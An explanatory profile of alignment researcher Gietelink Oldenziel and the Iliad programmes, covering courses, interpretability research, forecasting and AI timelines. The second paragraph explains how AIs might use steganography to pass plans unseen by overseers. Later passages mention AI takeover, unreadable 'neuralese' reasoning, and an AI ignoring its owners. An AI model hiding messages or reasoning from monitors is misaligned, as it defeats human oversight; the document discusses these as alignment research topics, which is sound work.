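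One day is about debate. Suppose two AIs disagree about the result of a computation with a million steps. One says what the computation looked like halfway through, and the other says which half contains the mistake. After 20 rounds, they disagree about a single step, which a person can check. Students prove that, in an idealised version, a judge with little time can settle any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take extremely long. They also study how this fails with real debaters, for example when an argument contains a mistake that neither side can find.

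Another day is about steganography, which means hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text. AIs might use it to pass each other plans that their overseers can't see. To hide a message without any statistical trace, the sender and receiver must already share a secret key with at least as much randomness as the message, so a random 100-bit message needs a key of at least 100 bits. But a much shorter key is enough if the observer has limited computing power, as every real observer does.

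These topics are demanding, which helps explain why Iliad wants students with a strong background. Iliad reported that participants largely recommended its first course, but that the teaching was uneven and the choice of topics did not convince everyone.

### Is mathematical strength the right thing to select for?

When Iliad announced its autumn programmes, it said it would choose applicants by "estimated mathematical strength". Wentworth had made an influential case for something similar in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024). He argued that most alignment researchers end up working on problems where progress is easy to see and neglect the ones that matter most. He proposed recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, because they would have a better chance of making progress on the hard problems instead of switching to easy ones.

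Selecting for mathematical strength makes some sense. Someone who can't follow the free energy formula can't tell whether SLT explains anything about neural networks, and it is usually quicker to teach a mathematician about alignment than to teach an alignment researcher mathematics. But a good mathematician won't necessarily choose a problem that matters, and can spend years on an elegant question with no bearing on real AI systems. Iliad also looks for research experience and motivation, but it hasn't explained in its announcements how it tests for judgement about what to work on.

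Most of the comments on Iliad's posts were about who could get in. One person asked why the programmes were only for PhD students. Iliad answered that the Fellowship wanted people of the kind who would have or be working towards a doctorate in a mathematical subject, but did not require the degree. Another person had taken undergraduate calculus and probability and taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis. Iliad said that would probably have been enough for the April course, which admitted 16 of 40 applicants. The entry requirements were therefore not very high at first. Applications per cohort then grew tenfold by September, to about 400 if the starting point is the same 40, which lets Iliad be more selective.

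A more substantive objection was to the course materials' use of the money pump argument to conclude that any agent that reliably avoids sure losses must act as if it has a utility function. A commenter who had previously argued against this claim was surprised to see it there without a reference to the counterargument. The objection is right about the passage as written, since the committee in *Crystal Healing* avoids sure losses without having a single utility function. Another module is more careful and teaches what happens when one drops some of the axioms behind utility theory.

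Iliad's speed makes mistakes like this more likely. In August 2026 its Director of Education described "a chaotic place" where priorities, job descriptions and reporting lines changed rapidly. Staff often committed to things before they had a clear plan. Hardly any module of the first Intensive existed more than two days before someone had to teach it, and Iliad didn't work out what it wanted summer fellows to produce until later in the programme. These details come from a recruitment post partly meant to attract people who like working that way, but few employers would invent them.

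Iliad is hurrying because it believes little time remains. In August 2026, when it added three more Fellowship cohorts before the end of the year, it wrote, "Timelines are short". In September Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that superintelligence might arrive by Christmas if companies kept racing. If that were right, somebody who began a fellowship in the autumn would have almost no time to use what they learned. The programmes make most sense if there are at least a few years left, and in that case Iliad would have time to write its lessons more than two days ahead. In planning for 2027, Iliad also assumes there is more time, and it intends to run two courses a month if funding and demand allow.

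The figures for staff, applicants and cohort sizes all come from Iliad, as do the testimonials, including one from a participant who called the first course "life changing". Nobody seems to have published what the residents, students or fellows did afterwards, or compared them with similar applicants Iliad rejected. The first Intensive only took place in April 2026, so it would be early for such a study. In June Iliad was still looking for a Fellowship director, whose duties would include tracking former fellows.

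## What has he argued about alignment research and the pace of AI?

### Agent foundations and its name

Gietelink Oldenziel worried early on that too few people worked on agent foundations. In one comment, he described an AI safety session at an effective altruism conference with about twelve tables, each for a different topic. He was dismayed that the agent foundations table was almost empty when nearly all the others were full.

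He returned to the problem in *What’s next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a November 2023 written dialogue with Nora Ammann and Matt MacDermott. Among other things, he asked whether agent foundations "in-the-broad-sense" needed a new name and whether the old one was "cursed", and he passed on suggestions he had heard, including "mathematical alignment" and "Agent Mechanics". Ammann was more concerned with getting people to agree on what the field covers. When he and Ammann announced ILIAD seven months later, they chose a broader label, calling it a conference on theoretical AI alignment with agent foundations as one of five tracks.

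He also worried about conceptual work that is "predictably irrelevant". One commenter shared the worry but thought demanding a clear path to impact would make the problem worse, because many great scientists laid the groundwork for their theories without one. Another commenter argued nearly the opposite, that nobody can build a field without first saying which problems matter, and that hoping for newcomers with totally new ideas is a kind of helplessness.

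In his shortform, he made a more general argument that supports the first commenter. He wrote that new research is hard for outsiders to assess, because if its value were obvious, somebody would already have done it. He thought funders would often do better to give money to smart people, or even hold a lottery, than to manage science closely. Choosing Iliad's students by mathematical strength fits this view. But outsiders can't assess crackpot work either, so being hard to assess is no evidence that research is good.

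In another early comment, Gietelink Oldenziel gave a reason to expect a theory of agents to exist. He noted that evolution selected humans for things like being well fed and having high status, yet they became able to go to the moon. He took this as a sign that general intelligence is a real and coherent thing, more than a collection of separate skills. He also accepted that a theory of agency and intelligence could make AI more capable, including for an adversary who used AI to search researchers' files. He had looked into "full paranoid mode" and mostly decided against it.

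### Finding beliefs inside a transformer

His best-known technical research came from computational mechanics. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, with Gietelink Oldenziel as the fourth of five authors. The first author was the neuroscientist Adam Shai, who had been writing with him about the theory's background since 2022. In a comment about their planned posts, Gietelink Oldenziel said that Shai wanted to add a lot of academic caveats, while he insisted on keeping the posts "short and snappy". Shai later founded Simplex with the physicist Paul Riechers, the paper's last author.

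A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). In the paper, Shai and colleagues studied what such a network has to keep track of to do this well. Nobody knows the full answer for English, so they generated their own data from a hidden Markov process. Such a process moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token at each step, and the network is given only the tokens.

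Their main example has three states and three tokens. The states are called A, B and C here, after the token each emits most often. At every step, the machine has a 90% chance of staying in its current state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the other two. The state it lands in emits its own token 85% of the time and each of the other two tokens 7.5% of the time.

An observer who knows these rules can work out how likely each hidden state is, given the tokens so far. These probabilities make up the belief state. It contains everything in the past that is useful for predicting the future, so two histories that result in the same belief state lead to the same predictions.

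Suppose the observer starts at one third for each state and sees the token A. The beliefs become 85% for state A and 7.5% each for B and C. Next comes the token B. The observer first allows for a possible move:

- State A: 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.7725
- States B and C: 0.11375 each

Multiplying each number by the chance that the state emits a B then gives about 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085. These add up to 0.1631, the overall chance of seeing a B. Dividing each product by that total gives new beliefs of about 36% for A, 59% for B and 5% for C, so a single surprising token has overturned a fairly confident belief.

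Because the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief state corresponds to a point in a triangle. Each token moves the point according to its own rule. Plotting the points for all possible sequences produces a fractal, which contains small, distorted copies of itself.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on these sequences using ordinary next-token prediction. They recorded its residual stream, the list of numbers (here 64) that each layer reads and adds to as the network processes a token. They then used linear regression to look for a flat two-dimensional view of those numbers that matched the correct belief states, and found the fractal. Early in training, the same procedure gave a shapeless blob, and the pattern sharpened as the network learned. This is good evidence that the regression was not imposing the pattern on the data.

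A second process tested whether the network represents more than it needs to predict the next token. The process repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. If you know that a new group of three has just begun, the first bit doesn't help you predict the second, which is random, but you need both to predict the third. The researchers found that the network did distinguish between belief states that give the same next-token prediction, though they had to combine activations from several layers because the final layer alone did not preserve all the differences.

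The result does not show that the network uses the pattern. A regression can find information that has no effect on a network's output, so testing whether the network uses the pattern requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. The processes were also tiny, and the researchers knew the right answer in advance.

Later work has addressed some of this. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how attention could produce such beliefs when it processes many tokens in parallel. They found that small transformers carry out a constrained version of the update, and that the constraint explains why the patterns in intermediate layers differ from the ideal fractal. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai and colleagues studied data with several independent parts. Five separate three-state processes have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a full belief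 over them needs 242 numbers, but tracking each process separately needs only 10. The transformers learned to track them separately. This makes it more plausible that large models do something similar, although nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary text to compare them with.

### Simplex and Timaeus

Gietelink Oldenziel is a founder of Timaeus and a co-author of the paper that Simplex grew out of. People often asked him how the two programmes differ, and on 1 October 2026 he answered in *Simplex vs Timaeus: Round One*. He wrote that the two have a lot in common. Both take a "fundamental science" approach to alignment, and both rest on a sophisticated mathematical framework inherited from a "bearded ur-figure", James Crutchfield for Simplex and Sumio Watanabe for Timaeus.

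Their theories apply to different parts of a network, though. Computational mechanics starts from the data and derives what any good predictor, transformer or not, must keep track of. It is about activations, which change with every token the network reads. SLT is about parameters, which change during training and then normally stay fixed. Both theories describe Bayesian updating, but in SLT the beliefs are about which parameters are right, and in computational mechanics they are about which hidden state the world is in.

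For the small transformer above, Simplex would ask where its activations lie in the triangle after it reads A and then B, while Timaeus would ask how its local learning coefficient changed as the fractal formed. One could measure both in the same training run and check whether new detail appears in the fractal when the coefficient changes. If it did, each theory would help explain the other's measurements.

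Gietelink Oldenziel had been quite partisan on this question in an early comment. He wrote that classical learning theory is flawed because it wrongly predicts that neural networks should overfit, and that SLT is "the correct way to understand this". Joar Skalse's criticism applies directly to that claim, because SLT alone doesn't explain why real architectures favour useful functions.

### Very low probabilities of doom

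P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In March 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study of 22 people who disagreed about this probability. The worried group, all experts in relevant fields, put it at 20% by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments), put it at 0.12%.

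In *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?*, posted the same month, Gietelink Oldenziel addressed the 0.12% figure, though he admitted that he had not read the report. As he presented the case for trusting the figure, superforecasters have something at stake and have beaten supposed experts in prediction markets, so we should defer to them, at least partly, on extinction too. Their very low estimates are then good news. He called them "Tetlock's anointed", after the psychologist who made them famous, which suggests that he thought this argument was too hasty.

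He had a point about track records. If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.12% to each of 100 unrelated events whose true probability is 1%, there is still a 37% chance that none of them happens and the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated. It would take about 300 such events to reduce that chance to 5%. Most tournament questions also resolve within a year or two, so the results are weak evidence of skill at forecasting decades ahead.

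The best reply is that a low probability doesn't always need special evidence. Most detailed stories about the coming century will turn out false, so someone who finds the arguments for doom weak may reasonably start near zero. A poor basis for saying 0.12% also doesn't justify saying 50%. The track record can't settle the question, so it has to be judged on the arguments about AI itself.

### Superintelligence by Christmas

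Gietelink Oldenziel now expects AI to move fast, but he started out as a sceptic. In an early bet, he paid $1,000 to Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, who would pay back $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there was no artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2030. Leaving aside what money would be worth after AGI, the bet only makes sense if you think the chance of no AGI is above about 91% (1,000/1,100). In a later shortform post, he predicted that language models would not scale to AGI. He thought one innovation was missing, an agent that can plan effectively over long periods with little data, and expected someone to find it in 10 to 15 years.

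By 18 September 2026 he had changed his mind completely. In *Superintelligence this Christmas* he wrote that a strong form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI, was plausibly imminent or already under way. If companies kept racing, he thought the world might be on track for superintelligence by Christmas. He acknowledged that this was much faster than any forecast, including *AI 2027*, which people had thought outrageously fast.

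An ordinary Christmas would not prove him wrong, because "plausible" could mean 10% or 40% and the prediction also depends on a condition about racing. The claim that self-improvement had begun is easier to check, and more evidence on it came out that autumn.

Much of it came from METR, an independent evaluator that had spent three months embedded inside Anthropic (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled since October 2025 and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) argued that AI must then be far more than doubling the speed of the research work itself, because AI assistance doesn't directly supply more chips or data, and researchers find the easiest ideas first. METR's findings call for caution because,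 as invertedpassion (2026) pointed out in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, METR had to redact many important figures, and Anthropic was about to go public and had an interest in looking fast.

Forecasters moved sharply towards his view after that report. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, said in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Patel, who earlier in the year would have guessed that superintelligence was most of a decade away, now expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 was plausible. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within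 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

Even so, these people were mostly talking about 2027 or later, and figures from inside the labs make December look too early. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that, among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents completed an estimated 46% of those they were given in October without help, up from 23% in March. If the odds of success keep growing at that rate, the figure will be about 53% at Christmas. An AI that fails at nearly half of these tasks could be very useful, but it is not superintelligent.

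Google DeepMind's figures were even less dramatic. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the lab had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer in November that self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains. Sceptics had made their case before these figures came out. One of them, Naam (2026), published *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* nine days after Gietelink Oldenziel's post.

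By early December, he seemed closer to right about the direction than most people would have guessed in September, though probably wrong about the date.

### What current AIs still lack

Five weeks before the Christmas post, *Features that current AIs don't have that future AIs will have* (August 2026) listed abilities that were still missing. The most important is continual learning, meaning that a model keeps updating its own parameters while people use it. He thought its absence was plausibly the main reason that AIs had not displaced most knowledge workers, because AIs do best where there is a huge amount of data, as in mathematics and programming, and struggle with the oddities of a particular job or boss. Continual learning would also make the common practice of testing models for safety before release less informative, since a model would keep changing afterwards. The other features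 concern communication. AIs might reason in "neuralese", passing activations along instead of writing out their thoughts in English, or share those activations with each other, until the many copies of a model like Claude worked as one global mind. The list is consistent with superintelligence by Christmas only if labs are about to solve continual learning or can automate AI research without it. The second is conceivable, because AI research involves a lot of mathematics and programming.

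The main objection was to the word "will". A commenter argued that labs could reasonably agree to ban neuralese, which would make it harder for people to read a model's reasoning, and that calling it inevitable excuses the people who build it. Someone else compared this to scolding a person who predicts higher bread prices after a bad harvest. The commenter answered that farmers who sell to the highest bidder do some good by encouraging imports, while lab employees should refuse to build neuralese. A third person doubted that any ban would hold. Yoshua Bengio had co-written a well-known paper on the value of being able to read models' reasoning, and a year later his name was on one about models that reason recursively in a less readable way. The objection seems right, because a handful of companies, unlike a wheat market, can decide against something, and Gietelink Oldenziel gave no argument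 that they won't. But it applies mainly to neuralese, and commercial pressure for continual learning is probably much stronger.

### Would AIs trade with each other?

The idea of one global mind had already appeared in May, in *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*. He was responding to a tweet by Séb Krier, who argued that most innovations come from cooperation and competition rather than a lone genius, and that most of AI's value would come from products rather than models. The post refers readers to *Four Ways Econ Makes People Dumber re: Future AI* (Byrnes, 2025), which makes similar complaints about economists. Gietelink Oldenziel argued that people need markets, prices and contracts because they learn slowly, can't share what is in their heads and can't directly verify each other's commitments. AIs may be able to copy skills by copying parameters. Frontier models were already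 the best at almost every task AI could do, with a few exceptions such as Go, so he expected one general system to keep absorbing the specialised ones. Asking how AIs will trade would then be the wrong question, because they might not stay separate enough to need to trade.

Several commenters replied that giving an AI the context for a particular job already makes it a specialist, and that the space for such context is limited. Continual learning could make this worse, since two copies that have learned different things may no longer be able to swap parameters. He answered that AIs could share summaries, and that the context for a job is probably small, since most people become competent within six months to three years and the AI will already have the general skills. He added that a system must always be told which job to do, but that one system could hold the experience required for many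 jobs at once.

Another commenter objected that some context is secret, a problem better memory wouldn't solve. Suppose two rival companies use the same model to prepare competing bids. Each will insist that its copy keep what it knows from the other, however easily the two could share it. The copies then have different information and work for different people, which is the situation economics was designed to describe. Gietelink Oldenziel could answer that a sufficiently powerful AI would ignore its owners' wishes, but then the companies would have lost control of it, and whether that happens is a question about alignment rather than about how minds combine.
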